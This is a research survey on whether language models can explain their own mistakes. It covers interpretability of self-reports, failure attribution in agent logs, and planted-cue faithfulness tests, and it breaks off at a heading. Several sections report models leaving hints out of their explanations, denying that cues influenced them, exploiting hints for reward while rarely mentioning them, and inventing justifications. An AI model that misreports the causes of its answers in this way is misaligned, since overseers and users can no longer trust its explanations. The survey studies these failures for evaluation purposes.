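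J = average of ∂h(final layer, later position) / ∂h(this layer, this position)

J, combined with the list of numbers the model uses to score each token, gives a pattern of activations for each word. This pattern shows how ready the model is to use the word. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations made up of a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25.

The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it had most of the influence on the model's reports. In one test, the model chose an item from a category, such as sports, and the researchers replaced that item's pattern with another item's before the model answered. Replacing only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while replacing only the rest did so in 5%. Some of this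 difference is expected because the method looks for patterns that affect words, but the small effect of the rest is more surprising.

The information a model reports can also differ from the information it uses to do a task. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was working on a Spanish text, it identified the text as French. When they asked it to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

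They found the same split in a counting task. The model could break lines at about the right width without any numbers appearing in its J-space. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear there. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. So a question about a count can bring a number into the J-space that was absent during the original task. If this also happens with letters, a model asked to explain its miscount might report a count that had no part in its answer.

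These results may also help explain why Claude described the school method for adding 36 and 59. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in its J-space one after another. A model might therefore be able to report intermediate results such as 21, but not how it added 4 and 17. Gurnee and colleagues did not test explanations like Claude's, and their method finds only concepts that fit in a single token.

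### Reports on learned preferences

Critics of concept injection can fairly ask whether a planted "bread" tells us anything about states that models acquire in training. In October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a state of this kind. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, had to choose between washing machines that differed in five attributes, such as noise and price. Each character had five hidden weights, p, drawn at random, and preferred the option with the higher value of

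U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

where each x is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The training examples showed the right choices but never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. Common sense about washing machines could not supply the answer, because the weights were random, and the model could not see its earlier choices.

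Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences long after it had learned to act on them, without any training on such descriptions.

The difference seems to depend on where the model stores its preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly trained weights layer by layer, they found that the later version of the model relied on layers five or six earlier than the first version did. In a smaller model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 led to better reports than also training later layers. This would be expected if results from early layers are easier to report.

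The researchers also tested whether accurate reports were grounded in the process that produced the choices. They trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately on its choices. The researchers then measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles of contributions, the average similarity between the two tasks was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. Accurate reports therefore seem to come partly from the same weights as the choices they describe.

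The two groups' scores overlap, so the method cannot establish whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model that reports accurately but has a low score could be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer for unrelated reasons. They could not explain why models with 4 and 8 billion weights tended to report the opposite of their real preferences.

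A preference is a lasting tendency, and the model described it without having made a choice in the same conversation. A chatbot with a similar ability might correctly report that it tends to answer "two" or "three" when unsure of a count, but that tendency may not have caused the wrong answer the user is asking about.

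## The view that a self-explanation is useful without self-knowledge

A model's explanation of an error may be worth reading even if the model has no access to its own workings. In one task, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch. The model looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) replaced that default with a made-up name, and the error disappeared.

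Anyone who searched the prompt for "xqc" could have guessed this cause, and so could Gemma if someone had asked. On this view, a model that explains its mistake is in the same position as any other reader. It can reread the conversation, apply what it has learned about similar errors, and suggest a cause. Someone who holds this view can agree with Sarkar that the suggestion has no basis in the mechanism behind the error and still use it as a hypothesis. Its value depends on how often such hypotheses are right and whether the user would have thought of them anyway.

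### How well models diagnose errors from text

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, collected 297 faulty outputs from four open models on tasks such as translation, school mathematics and question answering. For each output, one of the researchers described what had gone wrong. The researchers then gave other models the task, the correct answer and the faulty output, and asked them to identify the most important problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each diagnosis matched the human one. Qwen 2.5 32B matched it in 69% of cases, GPT-4o in 66%, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 65%, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B in 31%.

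The stronger models explained about two thirds of the errors correctly, but a correct explanation does not have to name a cause. Some of the human notes give one, such as a mistake in a retrieved document that the model had copied. Others only describe the fault. For example, one model had to rewrite a toxic sentence politely and replied to the sentence instead. A diagnosis that matches the note on this error is correct, but it does not explain why the model replied.

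The task was also easier than the one a chatbot faces when a user complains. The judges were given the correct answer, and the researchers had left out any output with more than one problem. But all these models are old now, and current ones would probably do better.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Diagnosis from text is harder when the text is long. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by searching the web and running code, and some systems combine several agents. When such a system fails, the decisive mistake may lie many steps before the wrong result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, define it with a counterfactual:

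t* = the smallest t for which Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

Here Z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table of films. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of them, and counted the film just below it as part of the top ten. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. The table was correct and the final answer followed from the comparison, so the decisive error was at step 16. A careful reader could find it from the log, without access to activations.

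Both groups' methods worked better than just asking a model to read the log. In Deng and colleagues' method, a model links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, picks out suspicious steps, and traces their effects forward. Wang and colleagues' method divides the run into subtasks, has a model write down what each should have achieved, and works backwards from the subtasks that fell short. The method also rules out errors that a later step corrected.

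The main benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the decisive step. Who&When Pro is newer and larger.

| Runs | Tested by | Exact step found by reading the whole log at once | Exact step found by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | Deng and colleagues | 15–18% | 49–53% |
| Who&When, 126 from automatically designed systems | Wang and colleagues | 13% | 52% |
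| Who&When, 58 longer runs from a hand-built system | Wang and colleagues | 5% | 29% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Deng and colleagues | 68–72% | 76–80% |

Models given a plain request for a diagnosis, the kind most users would make, rarely found the exact step on Who&When, but they got within three steps in 61% to 73% of the runs, about as often as Deng and colleagues' method. Length remains a serious problem, since even that method found the exact step in only 17% of the runs with 33 steps or more. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found no consistent improvement with model size when models simply read the log.

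The high scores on Who&When Pro should be read with some caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by planting an error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This gives good evidence that the marked step caused the failure, but planted errors can look different from natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in two of the agent systems, a classifier that read the reasoning of one step at a time picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. A method could therefore score well by recognising planted text, without working out how the run failed.

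Repeating a failed task can reveal more than reading the record of it. FAMAS, one of the methods Wang and colleagues compared with their own, repeats a failed task many times and looks for steps that tend to accompany failure. It found the exact step in 41% of the 58 longer runs, compared with 29% for their method, but used about eight times as many tokens. On the other 126 runs, it found the step in only 24%.

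A diagnosis can be useful even if it is often wrong. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that learns from failed runs by writing instructions for later ones. Accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis of the failures. Both models they tried improved, though only on spreadsheets.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

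An explanation should also help a reader predict how the model will answer if the question changes. If a model gives a patient's age as the reason he probably has heart disease, the reader should expect a different answer about a much younger patient.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this on yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People and model judges saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Explanations helped both groups. When the model wrote its explanation after answering, average accuracy rose by 32 percentage points for the weaker judge and 16 for the stronger one. Some of this gain may reflect a greater willingness to guess. On one type of question, the weaker judge was only 41% accurate without explanations,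 below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often declined to predict.

A larger study, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. In most of them, the model had to classify a short description of a person, for example whether an employee was likely to leave the company. The second description in each pair differed in one or two details. Five other models predicted the second answer with and without the explanation of the first, and the researchers calculated

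gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the wrong predictions, so the gain is 25%. All 18 models had a positive gain, ranging from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This is the most important comparison for the view that self-knowledge is unnecessary. Averaged by family, the gain was 30% to 36% with the model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the replacements. About nine tenths of the benefit was therefore available from a model that had no access to the first model's activations. (The remaining tenth may be a sign of privileged access, which is a separate question.)

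The method suits these classification tasks because the details that decide the answer are few and all in the text. Results are less encouraging on other tasks. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped readers predict news summaries, but that explanations for medical suggestions could be much improved.

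Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and odd behaviour in response to mostly real user prompts, which are closer to what a user would complain about. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour substantially. It correctly classified 73% of the edits that did and 74% of those that did not. It was no more accurate when it also read the explanation given by the model under study. Opus, a strong reader, had apparently already got from the transcript whatever the explanation contained, which fits Hong and Roth's finding that explanations helped the stronger judge less. A user who lacks the time or expertise to study a transcript may still gain something from an explanation.

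### When the cause is not in the text

A diagnosis based on the transcript is limited by the evidence in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues studied only causes they could change by editing the prompt, so their results do not apply to errors caused by a fact missing from the training text or a fault on a server.

A model can still guess at hidden causes from general knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without naming the causes that earlier research had found, and asked for five guesses about the cause of each. The known cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. One behaviour, answering an English question in Russian, came from training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. A serving fault like the one that put Thai characters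 into Claude's answers in 2025 could produce the same transcript, so the model can list both causes but cannot tell which is right by rereading the conversation.

A cause can also be in the text and still be easy to miss. Qwen3 8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts and wrote in its chain of thought that the show had been a big hit. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A reader of the transcript would probably have accepted the show's popularity as the reason and overlooked its place in the list, just as the shoppers did not mention the position of the stockings.

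A model's guesses about why it made a mistake are more persuasive than they should be when they are written in the first person. "I was distracted by the long conversation" sounds like a report of a private state of mind, so the user is likely to accept the guess as fact and stop looking for other causes.

Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

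Training can make this problem worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on first-person reports of their experiments, including error rates. The models learned to write similar reports about new mistakes without running any experiments. These reports helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because their specific claims were often wrong. Neither study measured how much human users believe such explanations.

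### How to test a proposed cause

Researchers should treat a model's explanation of its mistake as a prediction and test it by experiment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) has this requirement in its title. Karvonen and colleagues automated the process for about $1 to $2 per mistake.

Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. With the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. To test whether the surrounding code caused the error, the investigators presented the function alone. Gemma was still wrong about 93% of the time, so the surrounding code was not the cause. Then they renamed the two parameters "a" and "b",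 and the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had suggested that the results would stay between min and max, which the function does not ensure.

The same approach works for an error in a chatbot conversation:

1. Cut the conversation off just before the wrong answer, so that neither the complaint nor the explanation remains. Generate the answer many times with the same model and settings, and count the errors. If the error almost never returns, it was probably a slip.
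2. Remove the suspected text, or replace it with harmless text of the same length, and change nothing else. Generate the answer as many times as before.
3. Ask the question in a fresh conversation, with any memory feature switched off. This tests the effect of the whole conversation at once.
4. Look at the token probabilities, if the service provides them or the model's weights are public. When the answer is a single token, its probability before and after the edit replaces hundreds of runs. This does not work as simply if the model reasons first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to write.
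5. Ask a second model for its diagnosis without showing it the first one. It may suggest a cause worth testing. If the two models agree, this does not confirm the cause, because both may have made the same guess from the same text.

Two error rates, p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ runs, will usually differ a little by chance. An approximate 95% interval for the true difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

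Ten runs on each side are enough to detect an effect as large as that of the parameter names, but a tester needs about 300 on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a user talks to a chatbot about chess for an hour and then asks how many Es are in "seventeen". The chatbot says three. When the user asks why, it replies, "The long conversation about chess primed me."

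The user repeats the question 20 times after the chess conversation and gets six wrong answers (30%), and repeats it 20 times in new chats and gets four (20%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from −17 to +37 percentage points, so the conversation might have made the error much more likely, or less likely.

A programmer friend then runs the question 200 times in each condition and adds a third, a conversation about tax law of the same length:

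| Text before the question | Wrong answers in 200 runs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chess conversation | 60 | 30% |
| None | 36 | 18% |
| Tax law conversation | 56 | 28% |

The chess conversation raised the error rate by 12 points, with an interval from 4 to 20, so the chatbot was right that the conversation mattered. The difference between chess and tax law was 2 points, with an interval from −7 to +11. These runs provide no evidence that chess as a subject had any effect, although they could not rule out a moderate one. A better explanation would have mentioned the length of the conversation instead of chess.

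The chatbot's claim about this particular error is more doubtful. If the conversation adds errors but never prevents them, it caused 12 in every 30 errors, or 40% (95% interval about 14% to 58%), so this one would probably have occurred anyway. If the user accepts the explanation and asks all further spelling questions in new chats, nearly one answer in five will still be wrong.

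## Does the explanation name what caused the answer?

To judge a model's explanation of an error, researchers need to know what caused the error. When Lee asked six models about their wrong guesses, for example, "stereotyping" was a reasonable diagnosis, but no experiment had shown it was correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a cue to a question, such as a false expert opinion, and confirming that it changes the model's answers. Then they check whether the model mentions the cue.

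### How the planted-cue test works

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a way to test whether a model's explanation names what caused its answer. They added cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought.

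Later studies usually report an acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers where the text credits the cue / all answers that changed to the one the cue suggested

Suppose a cue changes 40 out of 100 answers to the one it suggests, and the model's explanation names the cue as the cause in 10 of those 40 cases. The rate is 25%. The other 60 questions do not count, because the cue had no visible effect on their answers.

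In 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) instead describes 25% as the low for some types of hint. When further training made a model exploit hints more often to earn rewards, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

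These results are about chains of thought. A model's chain of thought could name what caused an answer when its self-explanation doesn't, or the reverse, so self-explanations need separate tests.

### Hints in newer reasoning models

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Qwen3.5-27B. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

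The kind of hint made a large difference. The table leaves out the sixth, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 70% |
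| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79% |

The first hint resembles what happens in a long conversation, where a model's earlier answers can lead it to give the same answer again. If the low rate is right, models are least likely to mention one of the influences that matter most to chatbot users. But this hint was also weak, changing about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the stolen key. Young ran each version of a question only once, and models sometimes change an answer by chance. Such changes would make up a larger share of the 650 cases for this hint than of the 3,232 for the stolen key, and a model would be right not to credit the hint for them.

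The measurements also depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. A second method, which searched for key phrases and used three other models to judge unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 83%, compared with 70% for the first method.

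### What silence can mean

A model may fail to mention a cue because it has no access to the cue's influence, or for other reasons. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that the reasoning text mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases and the final answer in about 29%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression. That is a strong word, because the prompt asked the model to select an option and did not ask what had influenced it. But the gap does show that a model can leave a cue out of its answer just after writing about it in its reasoning.

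Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on how notable the hint seems. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Explanations can also be false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing a hint they had used in their answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, which left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. Then they drew many samples for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and a hint from a professor, this chance was close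 to 90% with 16 samples. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra samples hardly helped with less conversational hints, such as an answer in the metadata.

The 90% figure overstates how often a user would see the professor mentioned. A model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its samples has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 independent attempts, but a user normally sees only one attempt. Still, the result shows that Gemma could mention the professor, so one chain of thought that leaves the professor out does not prove that it could not.

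Their other experiment asked whether silent reasoning had any part in the decision. Suppose a professor's hint makes a model switch from A to B, and its new reasoning argues for B without mentioning the professor. The researchers can combine either version of the question with either version of the reasoning and measure two effects:

direct effect = P(B | hint, old reasoning) − P(B | no hint, old reasoning)

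indirect effect = P(B | no hint, new reasoning) − P(B | no hint, old reasoning)

If the indirect effect is above zero, the new reasoning makes B more likely even when the hint is gone. Zaman and Srivastava found this for the professor's hint in all three models and all three sets of questions. The hint had evidently changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. This counts against the idea that such reasoning has no effect on the answer, but someone reading it would still not learn about the professor's hint.

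A weakness of the study is that its judge was inaccurate. When the researchers compared its results with their own annotations, only 36% of the mentions it reported were genuine, and it found only 31% of the genuine ones. They repeated some of the tests on texts that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

### Asking the model afterwards

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested self-explanations more directly. The researchers asked models such as GPT-5.2 to choose which of two groups of people to save, for example five young people or six old people. A cue in the prompt, such as a user's stated preference, favoured one group. Cues shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, and some made the models less likely to choose the favoured group. In a second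 turn, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and, if so, whether that had affected its choice.

In 78% of the trials where a cue had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. The model only has to reread the prompt to identify the cue. The denial looks like a failure of self-knowledge, and Blandfort and colleagues present it as one.

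However, a cue may have caused only some of the choices it made more common, just as a long conversation that raises an error rate may cause only some of the errors. If the cue raised a group's share of choices from 50% to 65% and never pushed the other way, a model with perfect self-knowledge would deny its influence on 77% of the choices for that group. The effects behind GPT-5.2's denials may have been larger, which would make more of the denials false, but we can't tell from the 78% denial rate alone. DeepSeek V3.2 admitted an effect in 92% of its few backfire trials, and may likewise have admitted some effects that weren't there. A better test would be whether denials become rarer as the cue's measured effect grows.

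*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests models with a hint that looks like their own reasoning. The researchers wrote the hint into the beginning of a model's chain of thought, and the model continued from there. If its answer changed as the hint suggested, they asked the model to explain the change. The models did not give the hint as the reason.

Models that process images as well as text can also misjudge what influences their answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models saw one of two inputs, such as the text but not the image, and had to predict the answer they would give if they saw both. They mostly underestimated how often the missing input would change their answer. Two models still did so under four other wordings of the question. In 52 of 64 comparisons, their answers changed more than they had predicted, and in 4 they changed less.

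A model can acknowledge a misleading cue and still be misled by it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) reports that models that acknowledged such a cue more often could also make more of the errors it suggested.

### A false expert opinion

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models a strong planted cue, had them explain their answers, and then examined the models' internal workings. Each of the 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard was preceded by a sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the question and concluded that the answer was, for example, C. The named option was always wrong.

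Without the cue, the models chose the expert's wrong answer about 22% of the time. With it, the rate rose by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65 in Qwen3-8B and 64 in Llama-3.2-3B. The models then gave that answer almost nine times in ten, and the cue caused at least about three quarters of those answers. Unlike in the experiment with moral choices, few explanations that leave out the cue can be excused on the grounds that the model would have chosen the same answer anyway.

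The models then completed the text "Why did you choose (C)? Because". Their explanations credited the expert in 1.8% of items for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, 6.4% for Qwen3-8B and at most 1.8% for Llama-3.2-1B.

The format probably lowered these rates somewhat. A question that ends in "Because" invites reasons why C is correct. The explanations were also limited to 48 tokens, and longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often. A search through all 8,464 explanations found eight mentions that the original count had missed, and in seven of these the limit had cut off the sentence just before the word for the expert.

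The higher rate for Qwen3-8B is not a sign of better self-knowledge. Eftekharizadeh always asked the model to explain the expert's answer, even when it had chosen a different one. Qwen3-8B credited the expert more often when it had chosen a different answer (17% of items) than when it had followed the cue (3%), perhaps because it had no other reason to give for an answer it had not chosen.

### Three ways to look for access

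There are two possible reasons why the explanations almost never mention the cue. The computation that produces the explanation may not use the cue, in which case the reasons it gives for the answer are made up. Or it may use information about the cue without naming it, so that the cue affects the choice of words in a less obvious way. The explanation would look the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh examined the activations.

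Researchers commonly use three kinds of evidence to claim that a model uses some piece of information. Eftekharizadeh mainly argues that each kind can look convincing even when the model does not use the information, so each needs its own control.

The first kind is attribution, in which the researcher disables or replaces components of the model, such as attention heads, to check whether a few of them account for most of the cue's effect. Some components matter for almost any text, so the researcher compares the results with those for a random set of components of the same kind from the same layers. In an earlier test with a different cue, 24 of the 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B accounted for 91% of its effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as a matched random set. For the explanation, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the study's minimum of 2, and the cue's effect was too small compared with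 its random variation to interpret.

In the second kind, transport, the researcher copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. If the explanation's probabilities shift, the copied activations may have carried information about the cue, or they may have disturbed the model as any foreign activations would. As a control, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option. The shift was 0.194 with the original cue and 0.189 with the control, so almost none of it depended on which option the expert had named. In a more careful version that kept the text the same length, the difference between the two shifts was indistinguishable from zero.

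The third kind is recoverability, which means that the researcher can read the cue from the activations. Eftekharizadeh treated the activations h for question i and cue c as a sum of parts:

h(i, c) = α(i) + β(c) + ε(i, c)

Here α depends on the question, β depends on the option that the expert named, and ε is everything else. Subtracting the activations for one cue from those for another on the same question removes α and leaves the difference between the two βs. Averaging these differences over many questions gives a pattern, v, for a change from one named option to another. These patterns accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation between cues on questions not used to find them, so the model's activations clearly contained information about which option the expert had named.

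To find out whether the explanation used it, Eftekharizadeh erased the pattern from the activations:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

A separate intervention replaced the part of the activations along v with its value under the other cue. Both edits were made at the last token before the answer. The table shows how far they moved the first word of the explanation towards what the model would have written with the other cue. A value of 100% would match the effect of actually changing the expert's opinion.

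| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% | −0.02% | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.01% | Detectable when replacing, but negligible |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | 0.00% | Mostly not specific to the cue |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% | 0.05% | Passed on replacing, with a flaw |

The 0.28% for Llama-3.2-3B was the strongest effect. Erasing a random pattern with the same general statistical shape had less effect in all three repetitions. Eftekharizadeh then added a stricter control, which applied the same procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named. The resulting pattern should contain no consistent information about the expert's choice, yet erasing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had set the limit at 50% before anyone saw the test results.

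Llama-3.2-1B passed when its pattern was replaced, but the edit for the real cue was about three times as large as the edit for the scrambled control and about twelve times as large as the edit for the random pattern. A larger edit could easily have a larger effect simply because of its size. The cue was also weaker in this model, changing only 30% of the answers.

Another difficulty applies to all four models. When the expert's opinion changes from C to D but the answer under discussion remains C, the expert also stops agreeing with the answer, so either change could cause an effect.

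Eftekharizadeh concludes that access is "not established", which is weaker than saying that the models have none. The experiments could easily have missed such access. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edit affected one position in the second layer, where the cue was easiest to read, but the model may have used the cue elsewhere. The sentence about the expert also remained in the context, so the model could still read it directly while writing its explanation. These models are small, and the result may not hold for Claude, which showed some ability to detect concepts that researchers had injected into its activations.

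### When a document contradicts the model

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) studied a less artificial cause than a false expert, the conflict between what a model has learned and what it reads in a document. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 200 factual questions after reading a false claim. Half the questions were about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Earlier work had found that models reject false documents more often when the subject is well known, so an accurate explanation of the decision would reflect how well the model knew the fact.

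The study tested reasoning written before the answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false claim under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from both pieces of reasoning and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity averaged 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the model gave the same answer both times.

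For example, Claude twice read that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician. Both times it recalled that he was an astronomer, had helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. In one case it then allowed that a different Seki might have been a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim. Facts that appear in both cases cannot explain why the answers differ. But the similarity score mostly reflects a text's subject, so it could also miss a short phrase that did explain the difference.

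The models' confidence ratings were slightly more informative. On obscure questions, models gave higher ratings when they had known the answer beforehand, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Models also gave lower ratings when they accepted the false claim. The models wrote their reasoning before the rating, so they could have based the rating on that text.

Jeripity Venkata also looked for invented justifications, in which a model accepted the false claim and then said it had known it all along. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, wrote that The Hague was a village in Douglas County, Nebraska, where no such village exists. A program searched for phrases like "I know" near the false claim. It flagged 15% of the 363 false claims that Llama accepted and 4% to 6% of those that the other models accepted. A manual check found that about 40% of the flags were wrong, often because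 the model was only considering the claim. Correcting for this lowers Llama's rate to about 9% and the others' to between 2% and 4%. The program could also have missed justifications that used different phrases, so these figures could be too low as well as too high.

### Errors whose causes nobody planted

Results from planted cues may not carry over to natural errors. A planted cue is a single sentence with a strong effect, while a bias from training may be weak and spread over many parts of the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a warning from Hase and Potts, whose method for improving models' explanations of themselves gained 35 percentage points on planted cues but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

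Looking at activations does not yet solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's activations and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript. Their descriptions usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but when the researchers checked one tool's output for an explicit connection between the two, they found it in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. As with the recoverable expert opinion, finding a concept in the activations did not show what role it played.

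A convincing test would start with natural errors whose causes researchers had found by experiment, such as Gemma's mistake about the random number function, which almost vanished when they renamed two parameters. It would also need errors in similar code where the names were just as suggestive but renaming them made no difference. The researchers would ask Gemma to explain both kinds of error and check whether it cited the names more often when they were the real cause. The same comparison would test explanations that cite tokenization. Investigating 300 errors of each kind would cost roughly $600 to $1,200 at Karvonen and colleagues' prices, plus the cost of finding suitable errors.

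A clear difference would show that the explanations depend either on the real cause or on clues to it in the text. To tell which, researchers would have to change the cause inside the model without changing the text. If the model had miscounted the letters in a word, they could strengthen or weaken the information about those letters in the activations, keep the wrong answer fixed, and see whether the model became less or more likely to say it had been unsure of the spelling. They would also need to test an equally large, scrambled version of the edit to rule out that any disturbance makes the model sound unsure.

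## Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

When Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones written by a model from another family, about nine tenths of the benefit to readers remained. The missing tenth could have come from something only the original model could draw on. It could also have come from an ordinary difference in how two models read the same description. To find out which, researchers compare a model with an outsider:

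advantage = accuracy of the model's reports about itself − accuracy of the outsider's reports about the model

Suppose researchers know the causes of 100 errors a chatbot made, and the chatbot correctly explains 60 of them. If a second model reads the same transcripts and also explains 60 correctly, the chatbot's success is no evidence of privileged access. If the second model explains only 40, the chatbot may have had private information, or the second model may just be worse at interpreting transcripts. A fair comparison therefore needs a second model that is about as capable as the chatbot and has had the same examples to learn from.

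### Predicting one's own answers

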